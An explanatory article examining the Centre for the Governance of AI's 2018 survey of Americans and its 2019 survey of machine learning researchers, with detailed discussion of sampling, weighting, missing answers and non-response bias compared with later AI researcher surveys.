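# The Centre for the Governance of AI's surveys of the American public and of machine learning researchers

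## Who ran the surveys, when and why

In June 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults about artificial intelligence. In autumn 2019 it surveyed researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The second survey repeated many questions from the first, about which problems raised by AI matter most, which institutions deserve trust with the technology, and when machines might match people at nearly all paid work. Little earlier research had compared the two groups' views on how to govern AI.

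Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the Centre in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-run prospects. The Centre studied the politics of "transformative AI", a phrase its *About us* page used for systems whose long-term effects could be as profound as the industrial revolution. It left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, GovAI, which now focuses on the security threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose. Its research team grew from 11 people to 17 in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

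### From the 2016 survey to the 2022 paper

The series began two years before the Centre existed. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, surveyed machine learning researchers with Dafoe, Owain Evans and Baobao Zhang (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). They wrote to the people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers. Most of the questions were about dates, such as when a machine would write a bestseller or replace a surgeon. A smaller set were about safety research and AI's long-run effect on humanity.

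Zhang, then a doctoral student at Yale, and Dafoe next surveyed the public. They ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, on 13 and 14 July 2017. The main survey followed in June 2018, weeks after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. Respondents ranked Facebook last among the organisations they might trust with AI. The scandal could not fully explain this, because the pilot had already found unusually low confidence in the company.

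The polling firm YouGov carried out the main survey between 6 and 14 June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe published the results in January 2019 in a report, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They wrote that they had aimed for breadth over depth, and called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive". They later developed the questions on AI's problems and on trust into a shorter paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which is dated 1 January 2020.

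The next survey was partly an attempt to improve on a weak comparison in the January report. The public seemed to expect very capable machines far sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2016 had, but the two groups had answered questions that defined high-level machine intelligence differently. The 2016 definition required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2018 definition, machines only had to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang said that the definitions might account for some of the gap, though probably not all of it, and that the team would survey researchers again that year to make the results "more comparable".

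The team surveyed machine learning researchers from 16 September to 13 October 2019, writing to people with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. It gave them a definition close to the one used in the survey of the public. The team also went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016 and gave them the 2016 definition, to see whether individuals had changed their minds. A technical error omitted questions from some of the questionnaires. The team sent a corrected version, which researchers completed between 10 and 14 March 2020, so some answers in the 2019 survey date from then.

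The survey of machine learning researchers led to three papers. *Skilled and Mobile* (Remco Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined where researchers want to live and work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) covered trust, safety research, publication and military work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues) reported the forecasts in June 2022, but nearly all of them were made before GPT-3, the 2020 language model that changed many people's sense of what such systems could do.

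| Survey | Dates | People asked | Answers | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 researcher survey | 3 May–28 June 2016 | Authors at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences | 352 | Grace and colleagues, 2017 |
| 2018 public survey | 6–14 June 2018 | US adults on YouGov's online panel | 2,000 | Zhang and Dafoe, report of January 2019; Zhang and Dafoe, paper of January 2020 |
| 2019 researcher survey | 16 September–13 October 2019; corrected version 10–14 March 2020 | Authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the 352 respondents of 2016 | 524 (the 2022 paper counts 84 returning respondents separately) | *Skilled and Mobile*, 2021; Zhang and colleagues, 2021; Zhang and colleagues, 2022 |

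The two main surveys differ in how much outsiders can check. Zhang and Dafoe printed the public survey's questions with weighted and unweighted results, and planned to release the data and code six months after the report. For the survey of researchers, the team published breakdowns by group but withheld individual answers. The field is small enough that a reader might recognise someone from their country, workplace and citation count.

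### Why these two groups

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed the American public because they expected its opinion to influence AI policy, as it had influenced policy on immigration, free trade, international conflicts and climate change. Technologists and officials were discussing AI more and more, they wrote, but public opinion had done little to shape the conversation.

In their later paper, Zhang and Dafoe noted that companies, governments and campaign groups had issued dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI, and that these principles can conflict. For example, a more accurate algorithm may treat some people less fairly. They thought such conflicts could become ordinary political disputes once somebody tried to turn the principles into rules. This had already happened with facial recognition. Democrats opposed its use by the police much more than Republicans did, and several heavily Democratic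 cities and states had adopted or proposed moratoriums.

The interest in trust came from research on genetically modified food. People who distrust the food industry tend to oppose such food, and people who trust scientists and regulators tend to accept it, whatever the scientific consensus on its safety. If AI went the same way, the public's opinion of the institutions in charge could settle the technology's fate. (The survey did not bear this out: a person's trust in those institutions failed to predict support for developing AI.)

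Immigration is an awkward model for AI, though, because voters had argued about it for generations. In 2018 the researchers had to define AI for respondents before asking whether they supported developing it. An opinion formed a minute after reading a definition may be a poor guide to how somebody will vote once parties and newspapers have taken sides. Zhang gave the Future of Life Institute a simpler reason for surveying the public, which doesn't depend on predicting votes: AI will affect all of society, so the public has a stake in it and researchers should find out what people think.

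Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers because they thought researchers could influence how the technology is developed and used. Researchers work close to the technology, they argued, so they can spot new risks and devise technical remedies, and they can choose employers whose values they share. The paper describes them as an emerging "epistemic community", a political science term for a network of experts whose shared knowledge lets them shape norms and policy. It compares them with the experts who helped to establish nuclear arms control and the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. In a more recent example from industry, some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

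Maven shows that technical staff can influence what a company does. It is weaker evidence about the influence of the people in this survey, who were selected because they had published at an academic conference, whether or not they worked on a product. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may underrepresent product-focused researchers in industry, whose threats to resign over a contract would carry the most force.

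The argument for collecting forecasts was different. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers' expectations about the pace of progress could influence what they choose to work on, which makes the expectations worth knowing even if they turn out wrong. They added that leading experts in a field do not necessarily make the best forecasts about it.

### Who paid

Two philanthropic bodies, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, funded the public survey. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 survey. For the 2019 survey, the team used money from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, an Open Philanthropy grant for Oxford's research on the global politics of AI, and the Minerva Research Initiative. The acknowledgements in the 2022 paper also list other sources, including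 the Long-Term Future Fund and fellowship programmes of the OECD and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.

Several of these funders, like the Centre itself, were interested in AI's long-term risks, which probably helps to explain why a general survey of American opinion included questions about human extinction. We can't infer from this which way the answers would lean.

The Pentagon started the Minerva programme in 2008 to fund social science relevant to national security, according to *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025). WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020), published when the Pentagon first seemed ready to close the programme, reported that it was controversial and that its critics thought it had never quite delivered what it promised. The programme lasted five more years. The Department of Defense was still inviting full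 applications for a new round up to 28 February 2025, but Evans (2025), a researcher who lost grants in the cuts, was describing the programme as "shuttered in its entirety" by April.

The US military helped to pay for a survey that asked researchers how far they trusted the military and whether they would work on weapons. The 2021 paper attributes the research solely to its authors, who declared no competing interests. The results did not favour the funder, since researchers put little trust in armed forces and mostly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. By June 2022, Dafoe was also affiliated with DeepMind, one of the companies whose trustworthiness the researchers had rated in 2019.

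### The survey terms

YouGov took its respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer online surveys. The classical alternative is a random sample of the whole population, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. Because panel members choose to join, the pollster has to take steps to make the sample resemble the country.

Part of that work is weighting, which counts some answers more than others. Suppose graduates make up 40 percent of a sample but 30 percent of the population, and 60 percent of graduates and 30 percent of everyone else favour a policy. The unweighted result is 42 percent. If each graduate counts as three-quarters of a person and each non-graduate as slightly more than one, the result falls to 39 percent. Weighting corrects only for the traits used to calculate the weights. If people who join online panels like technology more than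 other people of the same age and schooling, weighting by age and schooling does not correct for that difference.

The surveys of researchers had a different problem. The team had a list of people to invite, but most of them did not reply. In 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers invited answered, a response rate of about 21 percent. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who don't reply think differently from those who do. This is called non-response bias.

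Grace and colleagues worried that researchers with strong views would be keener to take part, so they kept the survey to 12 minutes and didn't mention its subject in the invitation. They then compared respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not replied. The respondents had spent less time in the field on average (8.6 years versus 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700 versus 4,500). Grace and colleagues considered these differences small. This kind of comparison can rule out a large distortion from the traits it measures, but the non-respondents' opinions remain unknown.

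The margin of error measures only the chance variation in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the margin at the 95 percent level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. If pollsters drew many such samples, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. The margin does not include error from a skewed panel, non-response or a badly worded question.

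Researchers measure the effect of wording with a survey experiment, in which they give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. In one such experiment in the 2016 survey, some respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and their median answer was 40. Others gave the probability that it would arrive within 40 years. Consistent answers would have been about 50 percent, but the median was 30 percent, according to AI Impacts. Because the groups were chosen at random, the wording probably caused the gap.

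Wording can also bias answers through acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement because it is presented for agreement. The public survey asked whether respondents agreed that robots and AI "require careful management", an item taken from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll. A pollster can test for acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement and checking whether the two halves' answers are consistent.

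Zhang and her co-authors pre-registered both surveys on the Open Science Framework, publicly filing their plan of analysis before they analysed the data. This guards against p-hacking, in which researchers run many comparisons and report a chance result as if they had set out to test it. An analyst who runs twenty unrelated comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about one "significant" result by luck. In the 2022 paper they departed from the plan in one respect, combining individual forecasts by a newer method that is less sensitive to outliers. They also ran the registered method, and the year by which researchers collectively gave human-level machines an even chance of existing hardly changed.

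## How 2,000 Americans were sampled and how precise each answer is

In June 2018 YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its opt-in panel and kept 2,000 of them as the sample for the public survey. It chose whom to keep by comparing the interviewees with a set of anonymous records that together resembled the US adult population.

The records came from the 2016 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Each person's record has a weight, roughly the number of Americans that person represents. YouGov divided the records into groups and drew from each group at random, giving records with larger weights a better chance of being drawn. It then looked for interviewees who closely matched the drawn records on gender, age, race and education.

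Everyone who answered the questions had volunteered for a panel. Only the census records used to select them were drawn at random. Zhang and Dafoe summarise the method as drawing a random sample of American adults and selecting panel members who matched it.

Matching is never perfect, because a panel may have too few people of some kinds. YouGov corrected for this with weights, in two steps. It first pooled the 2,000 respondents with the census records and fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates a probability from several traits at once. This gave the probability, called a propensity score, that someone of a given age, gender, race, education and region came from the records and not from the sample. A high score means the sample has too few people of that kind. YouGov sorted everyone into ten bands by score, each with a tenth of the records, and weighted the respondents so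 that each band also had a tenth of the sample. If only 160 of the 2,000 respondents fell into a band, each would count as 1.25 people.

The second step was post-stratification, which adjusts the weights until the sample's totals match the population's. YouGov did this for people's choice in the 2016 presidential election, and for every combination of gender, four age groups, four racial groups and four levels of education. There are 128 such combinations, averaging about 16 respondents each. Including the vote was useful because people of the same age, race and education can have very different politics, and Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans.

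The weighting barely changed the results. Of the 2,000 respondents, 826 supported developing AI, which is 41.3 percent before weighting and 40.9 percent after. Weighting raised the share with confidence in the US military to develop AI from 48.0 to 49.4 percent. Matching had evidently already brought the sample close to the target population on the traits YouGov measured.

### How accurate such samples are

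An opt-in survey has no response rate in the ordinary sense, because calculating one requires a list of the people the pollster tried to reach, like the list of conference authors in the 2019 researcher survey. YouGov could count how many panel members accepted an invitation, but that would leave out everyone who never joined the panel, which is nearly the whole country.

Researchers instead test these samples against facts they can look up. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared six online surveys from the summer of 2021, each of about 5,000 American adults. Three used opt-in samples, and three used randomly recruited panels. Pew checked the weighted answers against government data on 28 subjects, including voting, health and work. The average error was twice as large in the opt-in samples as in the panels.

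Pew concealed the names of the firms, so that result can't be attributed to YouGov. An earlier Pew study, from 2016, is more informative. It tested samples from nine opt-in vendors on 56 measures, such as whether people had a driver's licence or had ever married, and found that accuracy depended heavily on the vendor. YouGov (2016) identified itself as "Sample I", which had the lowest average error of the nine. YouGov also praised the study's "careful design and judicious interpretation", though it had an interest in doing so.

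Researchers disagree about the accuracy of volunteer samples. In *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, MacInnis and colleagues (2018) describe a series of studies in which these samples were consistently less accurate than random ones, "sometimes strikingly so". They also cite researchers who think volunteer samples can be accurate and are good value. In some comparisons, even sophisticated adjustments such as matching and propensity weighting failed to improve volunteer samples or made them worse.

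None of these tests measured opinions about AI, for which no official record exists. If panel members are keener on technology than other Americans, the survey probably overstates support for AI. In the 2018 public survey, 735 of the 2,000 respondents had some experience of computer science or programming, even if only a single college course. Fifty-eight percent of them supported developing AI, compared with 31 percent of everyone else. YouGov did not match or weight on this experience. If 27 percent of Americans had it, rather than the sample's 37 percent, overall support would be about 38 percent instead of 41. Nobody has shown that the sample is off by that much, but the resulting error in support would be larger than the full sample's margin of error.

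### Five items per person

For a question that all 2,000 respondents answered, the margin of error on a result of 50 percent is about 2.2 points either way. Many of the survey's best-known results come from far fewer people, because Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent only a random selection of items: five of 15 global risks, five of 13 governance challenges, and five of 15 institutions that might develop AI. A separate question asked about institutions that might manage AI. The report gives their number as 15 too, but the questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B* lists 13.

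Random selection makes the people who saw an item a small version of the whole sample, so the design should not bias the answers. The cost is precision. Each governance challenge drew between 738 and 807 respondents, and each institution between 597 and 827. Only 573 people rated the harmful consequences of AI as a global risk. For them the margin at 50 percent is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 573) = 0.041, or 4.1 points

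Weighting widens these margins because the result depends more on respondents with larger weights. As a hypothetical example, if uneven weights made the sample only as informative as an unweighted one four-fifths its size, the margin would grow from 2.2 to 2.5 points for the full sample and from 4.1 to 4.6 for the question on harm from AI. Zhang and Dafoe used the weights in most of their published margins, but left them out when they combined the public's forecasts of high-level machine intelligence into a single curve. They had trouble fitting weights into the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times.

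If each of the 15 risks had an equal chance of being assigned, each should have gone to about 667 people, but food crises went to 1,073 and the other 14 risks to between 573 and 666. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The list may have included food crises twice by mistake, which would give about 1,083 people for food crises and 625 for each other risk, but that is a guess from the counts. Whatever the cause, it should have made the answers about the other risks slightly less precise without biasing them, as long as the selection did not depend on who was answering.

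Comparisons between items are even less precise, because both figures have a margin of error. Fifty percent of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 49 percent had it in the US military. The margin of error on the difference is more than 5 points, so the survey doesn't show whether Americans trust university researchers or the military more. Zhang and Dafoe's caution that their findings are more suggestive than conclusive applies especially to close rankings like this one.

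Analyses that pool several answers from each person can look more precise than they are. Zhang and Dafoe's regressions on trust have 10,000 observations, but these are five answers from each of 2,000 people, and someone who distrusts Google probably distrusts Facebook too. Zhang and Dafoe therefore clustered the standard errors by respondent, which allows for similarity among one person's answers.

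The 2019 researcher survey also showed each person five of the 13 challenges. With at most 524 respondents, each challenge received no more than about 200 answers.

### What happened to "don't know"

Almost every question in the public survey had a "don't know" option. Zhang and Dafoe usually count it as a separate answer when they report percentages. For averages and regressions, they replaced each "don't know" or missing answer with the weighted average of the remaining answers. Zhang and colleagues handled these answers the same way in the researcher survey.

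Filling gaps with the average doesn't change the average, but it makes opinion look more uniform than it is. According to CCTS BSC's *Missing Data*, a guide for health researchers, this understates variation and leads to too many significant results. If a share d of respondents said "don't know", the calculated margin of error is about (1 − d) times what the real answers alone would give. At 20 percent "don't know", it is a fifth too narrow.

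Rates that high were common for unfamiliar institutions. About one person in five had no opinion of NATO, CERN (the European physics laboratory) or scientific bodies such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 23 percent had no opinion of non-profits such as OpenAI. On the AAAI question, 625 of 792 people chose a rating. The unweighted average of their ratings is 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, with a margin of error of 0.07. Counting all 792 people as if they had chosen a rating shrinks the margin to less than 0.06.

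"Don't know" answers can also change how the institutions rank. Overall, 41.8 percent of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to manage AI, compared with 38.0 percent for scientific bodies such as AAAI, but more people had no opinion on the scientific bodies. Among those who gave a rating, the figure is 48 percent for both, and the scientific bodies have a slightly higher average rating.

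The replacement rule also shrinks differences between groups. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of men and women, men average 2 and women average 1, and a fifth of each group says "don't know". The overall average is 1.5. Replacing the missing answers with 1.5 changes the men's average to 1.9 and the women's to 1.1, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.8. The rule also shrinks the difference between two versions of a question in a survey experiment. Where more than 10 percent of answers were missing, the researchers added a variable to the regression to mark them, but this does not restore the lost difference.

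Zhang and Dafoe took the rule from the standard operating procedures of Green Lab, a group at Columbia University that runs experiments. The lab wrote these default methods, and meant the rule for missing covariates, the background facts about people that analysts use to make a comparison more precise. The rule requires the outcome, what the experiment is trying to explain, to be present. Zhang and Dafoe applied it to the opinions themselves, which are outcomes. This is riskier because missing outcomes can bias an estimate, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data* explains. For example, people with no view on AAAI might, if pressed, be more suspicious of it than people who had heard of it.

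This rule probably produced one of the survey's headline numbers. Zhang and Dafoe reported that the median respondent saw a 54 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. But respondents chose from seven ranges, which the researchers coded by their midpoints, and the midpoints nearest to 54 are 50 and 70. The average answer was 54, and the table counts all 2,000 people as having answered, so the "median respondent" was most likely someone who had said "don't know". The median among people who made a forecast would have been 50 or 70.

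For the researchers' forecasts, Zhang and colleagues excluded unusable answers instead of filling them in, which left 296 of the 524 responses. The exclusions included 12 people whose cumulative probabilities fell for later years and two who typed unintelligible text instead of a number.

### Small groups, the analysis plan and the data

Some subgroups in the sample are small. Only 195 respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering, and 176 were 73 or older. Zhang and Dafoe list the degree holders among the groups in which a majority supported developing AI, at 56 percent. The margin of error for 195 people is 7 points before weighting, so the true figure could be just under half. The majority is much more certain among the 735 people with computing or programming experience, at 58 percent with a margin of under 4 points. About 75 degree holders would have answered questions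 on any single governance challenge, and the margin at 50 percent would be 11 points.

Zhang and Dafoe pre-registered nearly all of their analysis, but not the part that found trust in institutions did not predict support for developing AI. They label that part exploratory, so it is weaker evidence against the research on genetically modified food than a pre-registered test would have been.

As promised, they also released the answers and the code that produced the report in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. Anyone who objects to the treatment of "don't know" can remove the filled-in answers and recalculate the public survey's averages.

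## How the researchers were contacted and who answered

For the 2019 researcher survey, Zhang and colleagues identified researchers from the author names that conferences publish. They emailed people who had papers at ICML in July 2018 or NeurIPS in December 2018, regardless of seniority or number of papers. They chose these conferences to match the 2016 survey, whose organisers had picked them as the two largest general conferences in the field. They also emailed the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey.

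One in ten respondents won a $250 gift card, an average of $25 per respondent for a questionnaire that took a median of 17.4 minutes. With 524 respondents, the lottery would have cost the team about $13,000.

Some answers come from the corrected questionnaire of March 2020, which Zhang and colleagues mention in their 2022 paper on forecasts. Their 2021 paper on ethics and governance gives only the autumn 2019 dates in its methods section, so a reader can't tell whether any of its answers came from the later round.

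### Two counts of the same survey

The two papers also give different response rates. In the ethics paper, 524 of 3,030 researchers (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. These figures are the same in Zhang and colleagues' May 2021 preprint and in the final journal version published that August. In the forecasting paper, 524 of 2,652 conference authors (20 percent) answered, as did 84 of the 352 people from the 2016 survey (24 percent).

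Resolving the discrepancy requires knowing whether the 84 returning respondents are among the 524. If they are, only 440 of the 2,652 newly contacted authors answered, a response rate of 16.6 percent. If they are not, the survey had 608 respondents and an overall response rate of about 20 percent.

The 84 returning researchers were probably among the 524 respondents. The ethics paper and *Skilled and Mobile*, the paper on where researchers want to live, both list the returning group as part of the sample before giving the total. The ethics and forecasting papers also print the same statistical comparison of 524 respondents with 446 non-respondents, which the forecasting paper labels "all responses". If the 524 did include the returning group, the 20 percent figure is too high.

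The forecasting paper states the opposite, but its figures are consistent with either reading. The team started with 524 responses and removed 214 people who had not answered the forecasting questions and 14 whose answers were unusable, which left 296. Those 214 could include the 84 returning respondents, who had received a different definition of high-level machine intelligence.

Other numbers remain unexplained. The two groups in the forecasting paper add up to 3,004 invitations, 26 fewer than the 3,030 in the ethics paper. Overlap between the groups can't explain the difference, because counting each person only once would make the total smaller than 3,004. One total may include email addresses that didn't work, but that is a guess. The forecasting paper's analysis of which 2016 respondents came back covers 472 people, although only 352 had answered in 2016.

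None of this changes the main difficulty. On any reading, about four-fifths or more of the researchers did not answer.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

To see who was missing, the team drew a random sample of 446 non-respondents and looked up their careers online. It did the same for the respondents.

| Trait | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
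| Works in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Works in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Current PhD student | 33% | 20% |
| Male | 91% | 89% |
| Works in North America | 54% | 59% |
| Works in Europe | 33% | 28% |
| Works in Asia | 12% | 12% |

The h-index measures both how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. Someone with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each. The shares in academia and industry add up to more than 100 percent because some people work in both.

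Respondents were more junior and more likely to work in academia than non-respondents. The differences in h-index, academic work and PhD study were statistically significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but the differences in sex and region were not. When the team included all the traits in one regression, only h-index and academic work still predicted who responded. PhD students' greater willingness to respond therefore seems to come mostly from their lower h-indexes and their academic work.

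Applying these figures to the 3,030 people in the ethics paper implies that about 20 percent of academics answered, compared with 12 percent of everyone else. About 26 percent of PhD students answered, compared with 15 percent of everyone else.

Zhang and colleagues found no "concerning levels of response bias". For the traits they measured, this is reasonable, because even a clear imbalance barely changes the results unless the groups disagree sharply. Suppose that 70 percent of academics and 60 percent of other researchers favour some policy. With academics making up 80 percent of respondents, the survey would show 68 percent support. Academics were only about 70 percent of the people contacted, so the correct figure would be 67 percent.

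The comparison can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar careers. For example, of two PhD students at the same university with the same h-index, one might worry about autonomous weapons and complete the survey, while the other finds AI ethics tedious and deletes the email. They would look identical in the team's analysis, although the survey recorded only the first student's opinions.

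Interest in the subject goes with particular answers, so the results could be biased if it also affected who replied. Respondents who rated themselves more familiar with AI safety research were more likely to support pre-publication review, a serious discussion of a paper's possible harms before it appears. If such people were also more likely to reply, the survey overstates support for review. The team has no familiarity ratings for those who did not answer.

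### How far off the results could be

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing at all about the people who did not reply. In the survey, 68 percent of respondents said that AI safety research should have a higher priority. Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who say yes, and q the share of non-respondents who would have said yes. The share among everyone contacted is:

r × p + (1 − r) × q

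The response rate was 17.3 percent, and q is unknown. If every non-respondent would have said no, the overall share is:

0.173 × 0.68 + 0.827 × 0 = 0.12

If every non-respondent would have said yes, it is:

0.173 × 0.68 + 0.827 × 1 = 0.94

The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 94 percent. The width of this range depends only on how many people didn't reply. For a single question, the range is slightly wider than this calculation suggests, because some of the 524 respondents skipped questions. The margin of error for 524 people is 4 points either way, but it allows only for chance.

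The extremes are not believable, though. The true figure could be 12 percent only if all 2,506 people who didn't answer the survey disagreed with the roughly 356 respondents who wanted a higher priority. Researchers also don't answer surveys because they are busy, have changed jobs or never see the email, and these things happen to people on both sides of a question.

Among respondents, 68 percent wanted a higher priority for safety research. If the true share among everyone contacted were only half, people who held that view would have to have been about 2.1 times as likely to reply as people who did not. This is because the odds of a yes among respondents equal the odds among everyone contacted, multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' reply rates. The respondents' odds are 68 to 32, or about 2.1 to 1, and the odds for an even split are 1 to 1.

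The traits that the team measured give some idea of whether that is plausible. Academics were about 1.7 times as likely to reply as other researchers, and PhD students about 1.7 times as likely as everyone else. If opinion had affected replies as much as either of these traits, the true share would be between 56 and 78 percent, depending on which side was more likely to reply. That would still be a majority, but the uncertainty is much larger than the margin of error.

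Uneven response rates could more easily have changed which side had the majority when results were closer to half. Fifty-nine percent of respondents supported pre-publication review, but if supporters were 1.7 times as likely to reply as everyone else, support among all the researchers contacted would be 46 percent.

The team already had 2016 answers from everyone it contacted a second time, including those who ignored the 2019 survey. These answers give some direct evidence of whether the people who responded again had unusual opinions. In 2016, the returning respondents had collectively given high-level machine intelligence an even chance of existing by 2062, compared with 2058 for all 2016 respondents. They had rated its likely effect on humanity at 0.48 on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), compared with 0.52 for the whole group.

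These differences are small, which suggests that neither optimism nor expectations about timing had much to do with who responded again. But the evidence is limited, because the first comparison includes only 49 returning respondents and the second only 68, and neither question was about governance. These respondents had all agreed to take part once before, so they can't represent researchers who never answer surveys.

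A better test would be to pay a random group of non-respondents much more to answer a few of the questions. If their answers resembled those of the original respondents, there would be much less reason to worry that non-respondents held different views. The team could also compare people who replied at once with those who needed several reminders, since late repliers may have more in common with people who never reply. On some subjects, the team could use public records, for example to check whether respondents were more likely than non-respondents to have signed open letters about autonomous weapons.

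### Other surveys of AI researchers

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their survey had a higher response rate than the other surveys of AI researchers they had reviewed. This seems inconsistent with the 2016 survey's response rate of 21.5 percent, which was higher than either rate published for 2019.

AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey several times. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, a response rate of about 17 percent, according to the project's *FAQ* by Katja Grace. In 2023 the project recruited from six publication venues instead of two. According to its wiki, it wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and received 2,778 responses. That is 15 percent of the working addresses.

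The project has since released results from its 2024 survey in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace mentions that tens of thousands of people did not respond that year. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was below 8 percent, roughly half the previous year's.

The largest recent survey comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 authors from papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before journals publish it. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and offered no payment. By late July, 7,595 people had started the survey and 5,318 had finished it. After removing people who had not ticked a consent box, the team analysed 4,260 responses.

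| Survey | People invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 researcher survey | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| 2019 researcher survey, ethics paper | 3,030 | 524 | 17.3% |
| 2019 researcher survey, forecasting paper (new contacts) | 2,652 | 524 | 19.8% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | about 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| University College London, 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 started, 5,318 finished | 7.6% started, 5.3% finished |

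The two research groups disagree about the London survey's response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6 percent, using a standard formula that counts partial answers as well as complete ones. AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent, which matches the 4,260 responses that the London team analysed. But the 15 percent that AI Impacts reports for its own survey includes everyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6 percent is the closer equivalent. The rates for people who reached the end are about 5 percent for the London survey and 14 percent for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which is a smaller difference than in Grace's comparison but still a large one.

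Payment probably explains part of it. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50 in 2023 and sent many reminders. The length of the mailing list may matter too. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent but predicted only about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another survey of AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, recruited authors in a similar way and had a response rate of 8 percent, according to O'Donovan and colleagues.

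A large number of respondents doesn't make up for a low response rate. With 4,260 respondents, the survey has a margin of error of only 1.5 points, but more than 90 percent of the researchers contacted did not answer. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in their questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

### The argument over low response

Most of the published criticism concerns the AI Impacts surveys, which have had far more publicity than the 2019 one. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online post about the 2023 results, worried about non-response and doubted that the survey justified its cost, calculating that respondents were paid about $138,000 in total. The commenter suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each. This is sensible because a smaller survey with a high response rate can be more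 accurate than a large one that most people ignore.

Other critics object to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and later regretted it. These objections are mainly about wording, but if researchers who reject a survey's premise decline to take it, the respondents will be more sympathetic to that premise than the field as a whole.

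Grace accepts that this happens, but thinks the effect is small. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about human extinction. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so not many people left when the subject came up. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied, and two said they disapproved of the likely consequences of such research.

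Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample, so it is hard to argue that a group of alarmed researchers produced the overall figure.

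Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded to AI Impacts' 2023 survey at similar rates. However, women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers overall, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84 percent as likely. Respondents in the latter group expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their group's lower response rate would have made the results slightly less alarming.

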